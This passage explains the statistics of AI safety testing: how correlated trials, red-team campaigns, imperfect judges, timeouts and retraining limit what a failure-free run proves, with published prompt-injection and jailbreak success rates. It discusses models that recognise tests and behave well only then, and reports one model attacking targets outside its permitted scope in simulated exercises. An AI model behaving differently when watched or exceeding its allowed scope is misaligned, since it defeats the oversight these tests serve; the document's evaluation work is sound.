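Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as the trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different tester, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, with nothing carried over from the first campaign. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse this arithmetic in their own favour by counting each probe as a trial.

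Suppose five testers each run a campaign of 100 probes and none finds a failure. Counting each probe as a trial gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate per probe, at 95% confidence. Counting each campaign as a trial raises the upper bound to 45%, but this bound is more useful because it applies to the chance that another tester from the same pool would succeed with the same effort. If each campaign had 1,000 probes and still found no failures, the bound would stay at 45% but apply to more persistent attackers.

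Even five campaigns may count as fewer than five independent trials, because testers who all work from the same published list of tricks may all miss the same weakness. Restarting one automated attacker with new random seeds gives independent trials of that attacker but shows little about other attackers.

A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it distinguishes well between acceptable and unsafe models. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so an unsuccessful campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If unsafe models failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence.

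If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five unsuccessful campaigns reduce the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of only 7.6. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, the tester has to try the campaign on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against them.

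## How much a clean run proves when independence is in doubt

A tester can draw every demand at random, reset the model each time, use fresh seeds and count whole conversations as trials, and still not be sure that the trials are independent. A clean run does not prove that they are, because one shared cause may have made every trial pass.

### A model with one number for dependence

The statistician Jerome Klotz proposed a simple model of dependent trials in the early 1970s. Its two parameters are the failure probability x (the p of earlier sections) and λ, the chance that a trial fails if the one before it failed. Devore (1976), in *A Note on the Estimation of Parameters in a Bernoulli Model*, calls λ a measure of "the degree of persistence in the chain".

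The overall failure rate has to stay at x, so switches from pass to fail must be as common as switches from fail to pass. This fixes the chance of a failure after a pass at (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). In a clean run, the first trial passes and each of the other n − 1 trials passes after a pass:

chance of a clean run = (1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

If λ equals x, a failure makes the next failure no more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. The table shows the effect of higher values of λ when x is 5%.

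| λ | Average length of a series of failures | Chance that 59 trials all pass | Clean trials needed for a 95/95 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent) | 1.05 | 4.85% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 112 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 70% | 559 |
| 1 | Never ends | 95% | No number is enough |

With moderate dependence, the test needs more trials but can still work. At λ = 1, every trial repeats the result of the first, so a million trials provide no more evidence than one. The inspector who took all 59 parts from a single lot had this problem.

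A clean run cannot be used to estimate λ, because λ describes what happens after a failure. A system with an x of 5% and a λ of 1 produces a clean run 95% of the time, almost as often as a system that never fails.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A tester who is unsure about λ could choose a prior for x and λ together, but few people have beliefs that detailed. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Povyakalo and others introduced in 2011, requires only beliefs that the assessor can justify. The result is the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

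In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) applied this method to doubts about independence.

1. The assessor states a prior for the failure probability x, based on evidence such as the system's design and the record of similar systems, and sets an upper bound that x has to meet.
2. The assessor states the probability that the trials are positively correlated (λ above x) and the probability that they are negatively correlated (λ below x). The assessor does not have to say how strong the correlation would be, or which values of x it would go with.
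3. The method finds the worst prior that fits. It assigns the doubt about positive correlation to systems that miss the bound and sets their λ to 1, because bad systems then nearly always produce a clean run. It assigns the doubt about negative correlation to systems that meet the bound and sets their λ to 0, which makes clean runs from good systems slightly less likely.
4. The assessor updates this prior on the clean run and reads off the probability that x meets the bound.

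Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system that must fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. This was the target for a secondary safety system at Sizewell B, ten times stricter than the target for the primary one. They imagine three assessors whose priors for the failure probability x are beta distributions with a mean of 1 in 10,000. The assessors are initially 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the target. Each assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation.

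In all three cases, confidence first rises with the number of clean tests, then peaks and falls towards zero. For the assessor who starts at 63%, the formula gives these values:

| Clean tests | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with 5% doubt each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 17% |

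The fall happens because a longer clean run makes it more likely that the trials all repeat the first result, even though that explanation started with a probability of only 5%. If trials are independent, even a system with an x of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, has only a 0.005% chance of passing a million tests in a row. A system whose trials all repeat the first result would pass them almost every time.

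The doubt about negative correlation has almost no effect. When x is 1 in 10,000, consecutive failures are so rare that ruling them out raises the chance of a failure after a pass only from 0.0001 to 0.00010001.

The same formula applies to the 95/95 test. Under a uniform prior, 59 clean trials give 95% confidence that x is below 5% if the trials are certain to be independent. A 5% chance that they are positively correlated cuts this confidence to 26%. The drop is so large because, under the uniform prior, the model has only a 5% chance of meeting the bound before testing, which is no higher than the chance that the trials are correlated. An assessor with good prior evidence that the model is reliable would lose much less confidence.

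### Why a few failures can leave more confidence than none

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended the method to tests in which some trials fail. Its example is a fleet of self-driving cars that should cause fatal accidents on no more than 1 mile in 100 million, about the rate for American drivers. Worst-case confidence eventually falls if there are no failures, as it does for the nuclear system, but it can rise towards certainty if a few failures are followed by enough clean miles.

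Suppose, for example, that a model's results have only two possible explanations. Either it fails on 0.1% of trials and the trials are independent, or it has a failure rate of 5% and a λ of 1, which means the trials all pass or all fail. A run of 1,000 clean trials has a 37% chance under the first explanation and a 95% chance under the second, so it favours the worse model by 2.6 to 1. A run with exactly one failure also has about a 37% chance under the first explanation, but it rules out the second.

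The failure shows that the test can detect one. Weaker correlation between trials remains possible, but it fits the results poorly. A model with a failure rate of 5% and a λ of 0.9 would produce exactly one isolated failure in 1,000 trials only about 0.3% of the time.

Each failure greatly increases the amount of clean testing needed afterwards, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor's doubt about positive correlation is at least as large as the initial confidence that the system is very reliable, worst-case confidence after a few isolated failures is zero, however many clean trials follow.

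### How seriously to take the worst case

The falling curve is a lower limit on confidence, and a reasonable assessor may be much more confident. The curve depends on allowing λ to reach 1. If the assessor in the table could rule out any λ above 0.9 while keeping the same 5% doubts, worst-case confidence would be 84% after 100,000 clean tests and over 99.9% after a million. The possibility of near-total correlation lowers worst-case confidence, but many ordinary causes of correlation, such as a busy server, have much weaker effects.

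The result also changes if the system might have no faults. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 70% confident that a simple reactor protection system is fault-free. Clean tests then never reduce confidence, because a fault-free system would pass them all. But with a 5% doubt about positive correlation, confidence can't rise above about 93%. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt to below 3.7% by some means other than clean tests.

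Salako and Zhao do not extend this concession to self-driving cars, because the software relies on imperfect machine learning. Nobody should expect a language model to be faultless either. But a narrow kind of failure may be impossible, such as a support model disclosing card numbers it has no access to.

If the assessor has ruled out the possibility that the system never fails, even a very small doubt about independence can matter. In one comparison, a system passes 100,000 tests and the assessor wants an upper bound on its probability of failure per test, with 99% confidence. If the tests are certain to be independent, the bound is 0.0047%. If there is a 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated, the bound is 10%, about 2,000 times higher.

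The Klotz model simplifies dependence by linking each trial directly only to the one before and keeping the strength of that link fixed. This suits a control program better than a set of separate prompts whose order doesn't matter. At λ = 1 the simplification hardly matters, because a single draw determines every result, whatever the order. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, later worked out the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure, but they returned to assuming independent trials.

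### Evidence that can reduce the doubt

Running more of the same tests cannot rule out a cause that makes every trial pass. Salako and Zhao list several such causes. The inputs may happen to be easy, the program that generates them may never produce the ones that trigger failures, or the judge may miss failures, and each of these possibilities needs a different check.

- To check the judge, a tester can mix known failures into the responses. If the judge catches 59 out of 59, the success-run formula supports a detection rate of at least 95% for failures of that kind.
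- To check the whole test, the tester can run it on a model known to have the fault. A clean result would then expose the test as useless.
- To check the source of demands, the tester can confirm that it is able to produce the demands on which earlier versions failed.
- To break a link between trials, the tester can change whatever they share, for instance by using another judge or running part of the test on another day.

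If earlier versions of the model occasionally failed on isolated trials in the same test, a λ near 1 is hard to believe, at least for the kinds of failure that appeared.

### A single cause that makes every trial pass

Trials of a language model can be totally correlated even when no response influences the next. Suppose the judge is another language model that accepts any medical advice written in a confident tone. If the tested model always writes in that tone, its dangerous advice passes in every trial, even with resets and fresh seeds.

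A model that recognises tests can have the same effect. Suppose a frozen model gives unsafe responses to 20% of users' requests but never to prompts that look like tests. If all 59 prompts look like tests, all 59 responses pass. The trials may be independent, and they are good evidence about how the model behaves on such prompts. For a claim about users, however, they all share one cause, because whether the prompts look like tests is settled once for the whole set, just as the choice of resin is settled once for a lot.

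Kaur argues that this limits what any number of trials can show. Suppose the model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, and the model's safety affects the tester's observations only through that policy. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that processing data cannot add information about its source. All the trials together therefore cannot reveal more about the model's safety than the policy would.

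Suppose safe models always behave well in tests, and an unsafe model has a 10% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout. A clean run of any length can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of ten. If the chance of recognition is 50%, the limit is a factor of two.

The limit also affects red teaming. Suppose Kaur's campaign, which succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, is used on a model that, if unsafe, has a 50% chance of detecting a campaign and resisting it completely. One unsuccessful campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.6, instead of nine. If the model detects or misses each campaign independently, five unsuccessful campaigns reduce the odds by a factor of 12. If it detects either all five or none, they reduce the odds by a factor of just 1.2, less than one campaign alone. As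 in the nuclear example, a long clean record starts to suggest a shared cause more than a good system, because some campaigns should succeed even against an acceptable model.

Kaur points out that if the target recognises tests and behaves differently during them, the success rate measured on a model known to have the fault overstates how well the test works on the target. The rate applies to the target only if both models are about equally good at recognising tests and about equally likely to change their behaviour when they do.

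Kaur does not claim the argument proves that the limit is tight. The argument also assumes that the model follows one policy for the whole test. If it instead recognises only some prompts, it will still fail on the others, and a long enough test will reveal those failures.

### Whether current models recognise tests

Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The top-scoring model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one about 89% of the time. At each of the three companies with several models in the study, the newest model did best.

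A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted or act on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model for deception and sabotage. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Given this awareness and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Li and colleagues note that such counts are a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

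Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo that directly edited a model's reasoning. Suppressing thoughts about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting them reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such thoughts had at most small effects on their answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model, judging by its internal activity, appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities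 that vary independently.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated security exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and it often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. The institute notes that these failures are much weaker evidence of what the model would do in a real environment if it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated.

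These findings do not justify assuming that every clean run is a performance, but they make it hard to rule out that a given one is. Tests that resemble real use can make a performance less likely. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and an older model continue about 54,000 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's tests. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than the older model. Among tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so awareness that Astra expressed does not explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still could.

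## How the definition of failure changes what is counted

Even a realistic test with independent trials needs a written rule for what counts as a failure. Two testers can apply different rules to the same transcripts and correctly report very different failure rates. The rule must also define a trial, because a 1% failure rate when each trial is one response is very different from a 1% failure rate when each trial is a hundred attempts.

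Suppose a shop's support model must not disclose customers' addresses. A tester runs 200 conversations, and in each one a simulated caller asks five times for someone else's address. The model discloses nothing in 180 conversations. In 16 it reveals at least part of the address once, and in four it does so all five times. Most of these disclosures include only a town, but three conversations include a full address.

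| What counts as a failure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A response that discloses anything | 36 of 1,000 responses | 3.6% |
| A conversation with at least one disclosure | 20 of 200 conversations | 10% |
| A conversation with a disclosure in all five responses | 4 of 200 conversations | 2% |
| A conversation that discloses a full address | 3 of 200 conversations | 1.5% |

The full-address rule sets a severity threshold. Zhao lists average severity as another possible measure, but the success-run formula requires each trial to be marked as a pass or a failure, so the tester has to choose a threshold. Littlewood and Strigini advise counting each class of failure separately if the requirements for them differ. The tester should set the threshold before the test, because raising it afterwards can make almost any result count as failure-free.

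If the model had disclosed nothing in the 200 conversations, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of such conversations include a disclosure. That bound would also cover the other three rates, because none of them can exceed the share of conversations with at least one disclosure. If the tester had counted only full addresses and found none, the result would not bound the rate of smaller disclosures.

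Kaur argues that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule, the method of attack and the way the tester samples, as well as on the model. A stricter judge that flags borderline responses raises p, the probability that a trial counts as a failure, which can make a rare kind of failure common enough to test for.

The choice of trial also matters in published results. In tests about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that 99.3% of Claude Fable 5.1's single responses to risky requests were harmless, but that it handled only 60% of longer conversations appropriately. The two tests used different prompts, and the conversations it handled inappropriately were not necessarily harmful. With the standing instructions used on Anthropic's own website, it handled 94% of the longer conversations appropriately.

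### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Consider two models that each fail on 1% of responses. One has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt. The other always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Someone picks a prompt at random and sends it repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation.

| What counts as a failure | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
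| A single response fails | 1% | 1% |
| At least one of 10 responses fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least one of 100 responses fails | 63% | 1% |
| Both of two responses fail | 0.01% | 1% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99^100. For any model, the chance of at least one failure in m attempts at a prompt is E[1 − (1 − q)^m], where q is the prompt's failure probability and the expectation is over prompts. This chance lies between p, the average of q, and 1 − (1 − p)^m. It is close to p when repeated responses to a prompt nearly always agree.

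The right definition of failure depends on who uses the model. For a user who asks once and accepts the response, the relevant rate is the fraction of responses that fail. An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant rate is how often at least one of m attempts produces a failure, where m is the number of attempts the attacker can make before someone notices. For a programmer who can check the model's code and ask again, the model fails only if every attempt is wrong.

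In a one-off, high-stakes use, such as a nurse asking for a drug dose in an emergency, the user gets no second attempt, and a clumsy sentence does no harm. The relevant rate is therefore the chance that a single conversation ends in a serious failure.

A test with one response per prompt and no failures is very weak evidence about how a model handles persistent attackers. If 59 random prompts each get one good response, the 95% upper bound on p, the chance that a single response fails, is 4.95%, but the bound on the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts at the same prompt is 99.4%. Lowering that second bound to 5% takes about 5,840 prompts with one good response each, or 59 prompts with 100 good responses each, which is almost the same number of responses.

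### Attack success by number of attempts

Some developers publish success rates for several different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. The best-documented case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email.

The table compares published rates with rates calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming that every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from the technology news site VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. Only the last three rows use the same benchmark.

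| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |

Every published rate is below the prediction, as expected if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The gap varies, so a tester has to make 100 attempts to measure the rate for that number.

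Two other results for Opus 5 closely resemble the two imaginary models. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of the coding attempts and 0.54% of the computer-use attempts. The coding successes were spread over 13 scenarios, but all of the computer-use successes, about 15, were in a single scenario.

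Fourteen computer-use scenarios are also little evidence. Even if they were a random sample, one broken scenario would leave a 95% upper bound of about 30% on the share of scenarios that this attacker can break, regardless of the 2,800 attempts.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, adding a safeguard lowered the success rate per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of broken scenarios from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

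Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up and risk being caught with each attempt. The right m for a real service may be well below 200. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test included.

Readers can easily mistake the share of attacks that succeed for the chance that at least one succeeds. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported a 1.4% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, which is the share of individual attacks that worked. If the attempts in each environment were independent repeats, the chance of at least one success in 100 could be anywhere from 1.4% to 76%.

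VentureBeat compared the documents for four companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that only Anthropic's showed how success rose with the number of attempts.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates have no sound basis. For a comparison to be sound, they say, the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each published rate must validly measure its probability.

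The main example is a study that compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 model. An attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt had a success rate of 31%, and one that varies the settings for choosing words had a success rate of 89%. But the researchers collected one response per prompt for the first attack and 392 for the second, and judged only the most promising of the 392. If an attack succeeds on a prompt just 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%.

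Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the study with 100 prompts, taking 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because more prompts occasionally produced a success. The settings mattered mainly because the attacker could keep the best of many responses.

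Repeating a prompt can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 prompts 50 times at a very high temperature, with no other attack method, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 attack methods had a success rate of 88% on the same model in the study that supplied the prompts, though the two studies used different judges.

Some of those successes should not count as failures. The 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activities.

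Rankings can also depend on the test. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic gives attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's average rates for indirect attacks as 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94%, which reverses the order. The attacks and measures differ, so neither ranking refutes the other. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards but its competitors' models as publicly available, possibly with safeguards.

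### The judge as a measuring instrument

A judge's sensitivity, written s, is the probability that it flags a real failure. Littlewood and Strigini call this the coverage of the test oracle. If the judge raises no false alarms, it flags a random trial with probability s × p, so the chance that it flags nothing in n trials is

(1 − s·p)^n.

A clean run therefore bounds s·p, the rate of flagged failures, not p, the rate of real failures. After 59 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on s·p is 4.95%. If s is 0.7, the bound on p is 4.95% / 0.7, or about 7.1%. To restore the 95/95 claim, the tester needs 85 clean trials, the smallest n for which (1 − 0.7 × 0.05)^n is at most 5%.

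| Sensitivity | Bound on real failures after 59 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95/95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.95% | 59 |
| 0.9 | 5.5% | 66 |
| 0.7 | 7.1% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 119 |

False alarms make a clean run harder to get. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of good responses, it will flag at least one response in 45% of 59-trial runs, even when the model never fails. Littlewood and Strigini consider some false alarms acceptable if they allow the judge to miss fewer failures, because a person can review what the judge flags. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) rechecked every apparent jailbreak in this way. But such a review can't find failures the judge missed, and a clean run has no flagged responses to review.

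Judge errors can also create differences between models' measured success rates. If α is the true success rate, s is the share of successes that the judge correctly flags, and f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is s·α + f(1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rate is 46% for the model whose successes the judge misses more often and 60% for the one whose harmless responses it wrongly flags more often. They cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made that error with other models.

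### Blind spots and audits

The correction for sensitivity works only if s is right for the model being tested. Suppose 70% of an older medical model's failures were insults and 30% were wrong drug doses. One judge catches each failure of either kind with probability 0.7. Another catches every insult but misses every wrong dose. On the older model, both judges have a sensitivity of 0.7.

The developer then trains a new model that never insults anyone but gives a wrong dose in 20% of its responses. The judge that errs at random flags about 14% of responses, so the chance that it passes all 59 trials is about 0.01%. The judge with the blind spot always passes all 59, because its sensitivity for this model is zero. The tester, still assuming a sensitivity of 0.7, would then claim that at most 7.1% of responses are failures.

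Having the same judge grade each response again corrects only random errors. If the judge misses failures at random, two independent verdicts on each response raise the sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.91. A judge that doesn't recognise wrong doses will miss them both times. Adding more prompts doesn't help either, as with other causes that make every trial pass.

An audit can find the judge's blind spot. An expert assesses a random sample of responses, including ones the judge passed, without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the example, an expert who checked 59 responses would be almost certain to find a wrong dose. If the expert finds no failures in 59 responses to separate random prompts, the audit alone supports a 95/95 claim, which then depends on the expert's sensitivity instead of the judge's.

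If the judge also finds no failures in 1,000 responses, the upper bound on the rate of the kinds of failure it can recognise is 0.3%. The audit's 5% bound still applies to all other failures, so enlarging the audit may be more useful than enlarging the automated test.

An estimate of s from known failures is also uncertain. If the judge catches 28 of 40 known failures, the observed sensitivity is 0.7, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.53. Allowing for this as well as the uncertainty from the 59 clean trials raises the 95% bound on p from 7.1% to about 11%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack method, since a figure from one may not apply to another.

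### Refusals, timeouts and invalid runs

Suppose a tester starts 70 agent runs, of which 59 pass and 11 run out of time. Dropping the 11 leaves 59 passes and no failures, which appears to meet the 95/95 standard (95% confidence that at least 95% of runs pass). But the test then covers only runs that finish, rather than all runs that a user starts. If a timeout counts as a failure, the failure rate is 16%, with a 95% upper bound of about 25%. As with abandoned conversations, the discarded runs may be the most likely to go wrong.

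Replacing each timed-out prompt with a new one until 59 runs finish has the same effect, because it removes slow prompts from the operational profile. Running the same prompt again keeps the profile but gives the model a second attempt, so only two timeouts in a row count as a failure. A rerun is harmless if the fault had nothing to do with the system under test, for instance if the tester's computer crashed before sending the prompt.

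Littlewood and Strigini similarly advise that when something suspicious happens during a run, the tester should let the run continue until it is clear whether it passes or fails. Stopping such runs early and counting them as failures saves time but may overstate the failure rate.

Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the claim being tested. A refusal is a pass if the claim is that a model doesn't help attackers, but refusing a legitimate question is a failure if the claim is that the model serves customers. The security company Reco found that two Claude models earned nearly identical safety scores in its own attack tests, although Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. A tester who discarded empty responses as invalid would keep 39 of every 100 trials for Fable 5 and 99 for Opus 4.8. If one trial in every 100 produced a harmful response, discarding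 the empty ones would raise Fable 5's failure rate from 1% to 2.6% and barely change Opus 4.8's.

When a model is blocked from answering, another sometimes answers instead. Anthropic's prompt-injection tests of Fable 5.1 included this kind of fallback, to the older Opus 4.8. Such a trial tests the whole service, so its result may differ from the new model's alone. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was slightly less aligned on some measures with fallback to Opus 4.8 than without it, because the older model had lower alignment scores.

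A dispute reported by SecurityWeek concerned both which outputs counted as trials of Fable 5 and what counted as a failure. A researcher had shared outputs as evidence that the model's safeguards could fail. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public.

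## Copies, updates and retrained models

A run without failures is evidence only about the frozen model that was tested, because the randomly drawn prompts represent only that model's future uses. Testing it on more prompts cannot support the broader claims developers often want to make, such as that their training method produces safe models or that next month's version will be as good as this month's.

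### When the unit is a training run

A training recipe is everything a developer specifies before training a model, including the data, the stages of training and the settings. Following the same recipe twice produces two different models, because each run starts from different random numbers and uses the data in a different random order. If the claim is about the recipe, the unit is a training run, so a developer who has tested one finished model has tested one unit.

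The success-run formula then has n = 1. With R at 0.95, the confidence is 1 − 0.95, or 5%. One passing model therefore gives only 5% confidence that at least 95% of runs would pass, however many prompts it answered. At the usual 95% confidence, it supports only the claim that at least 5% of runs would pass. Similarly, someone who presses one lamp's switch 59 times learns very little about the product line, though they learn a good deal about that lamp.

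A 95/95 claim about the recipe takes at least 59 training runs if the test on each model is never wrong. A 59-prompt test can pass a bad model up to 4.85% of the time, which raises the number to 62. Few developers could afford that many runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier project in which each run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia chip. At that rate, 62 runs would take about 930,000 hours.

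A developer who trains several models may release only the one that did best in testing. The discarded models still count in any claim about the training recipe. Selecting the best performer can also make the released model look more reliable than it is. If 20 runs all produce models that fail on 5% of prompts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them completes a 59-prompt test without a failure. Testing the chosen model again on freshly drawn prompts removes this bias.

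### How much retrained models differ

One training run per recipe would be enough if every run produced a model that behaved the same way. Chang and colleagues tested this for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They took models from three separate runs of each of 25 recipes for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 small models of a billion weights each. Every model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a program judged which responses were refusals.

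For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the failure rates agreed from prompt to prompt, correcting for the limited number of responses.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same recipe, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the recipe | 0.779 |

A second run of the same training recipe was therefore almost as different from the first as a run on other data. Reusing the random seed hardly reduced the difference. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, the models had an average correlation of only 0.844, because the hardware does not do the calculations identically each time.

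The overall failure rate also varied between models. The recipe accounted for 49% of this variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. A researcher who compared two recipes using one model from each would have ranked them wrongly 23.4% of the time. The judging program missed many refusals, so the failure rates are too high. But human labels for four of the models also showed closer agreement between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs.

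Whether a safety measure works can even depend on the seed. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for giving dangerous advice and tried several ways to stop the bad behaviour from spreading beyond the training context. Only one measure worked with every seed. With each of the others, including an established method, the behaviour spread in at least one run. A developer who tested only one seed could therefore have approved a measure that fails with another.

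When runs vary this much, recipes can be compared by running each one several times, as Jose and Stastny (2026) did in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, then scored it for misalignment, such as deception and blackmail in simulated scenarios. Five runs of this recipe scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four runs that added a stage of training on documents presenting such cheating as acceptable scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

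When each run counts as one trial, the p-value for this difference was 0.008, the lowest possible when comparing four runs with five. With a single run of each recipe, the same statistical test could not have detected any difference, even with a million prompts. Jose and Stastny warn that error bars calculated from test responses can understate the variation between runs.

Small amounts of extra training also give different results with different seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model further on ordinary, harmless instructions, using five seeds. The model then fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap may come from the random choice of words during the test.

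*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) separates variation between training runs from variation between tests of the same model. Training meant to change the model's style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three seeds. Two tests of one finished model differed by only 0.01 points. The two smaller increases could be due to the choice of questions, but the comparison still shows why repeating a test on one model cannot replace repeating the training.

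Larger models may differ less from run to run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last part of two small Qwen models 80 times and retrained them. Some runs of the smaller model learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format while others scored near zero, but the larger model learned the format consistently. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that runs of larger models became more alike again late in training, while runs of smaller models did not.

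The evidence on jailbreaks is less encouraging. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between separate runs was 0.78 for models with 150 million weights and 0.81 for models with a billion. O'Brien and colleagues observed the failures they reported in a model with 120 billion weights. None of these experiments repeated the full training of a model as large as those companies now sell, so how much runs vary at that size remains uncertain.

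### What copies share

Copying a finished model adds no new units, because every copy has the same weights and therefore the same failure probability on every prompt. Moulded parts, by contrast, have partly separate defects. An air bubble in one part is weak evidence about the next, though bad resin sometimes affects a whole batch.

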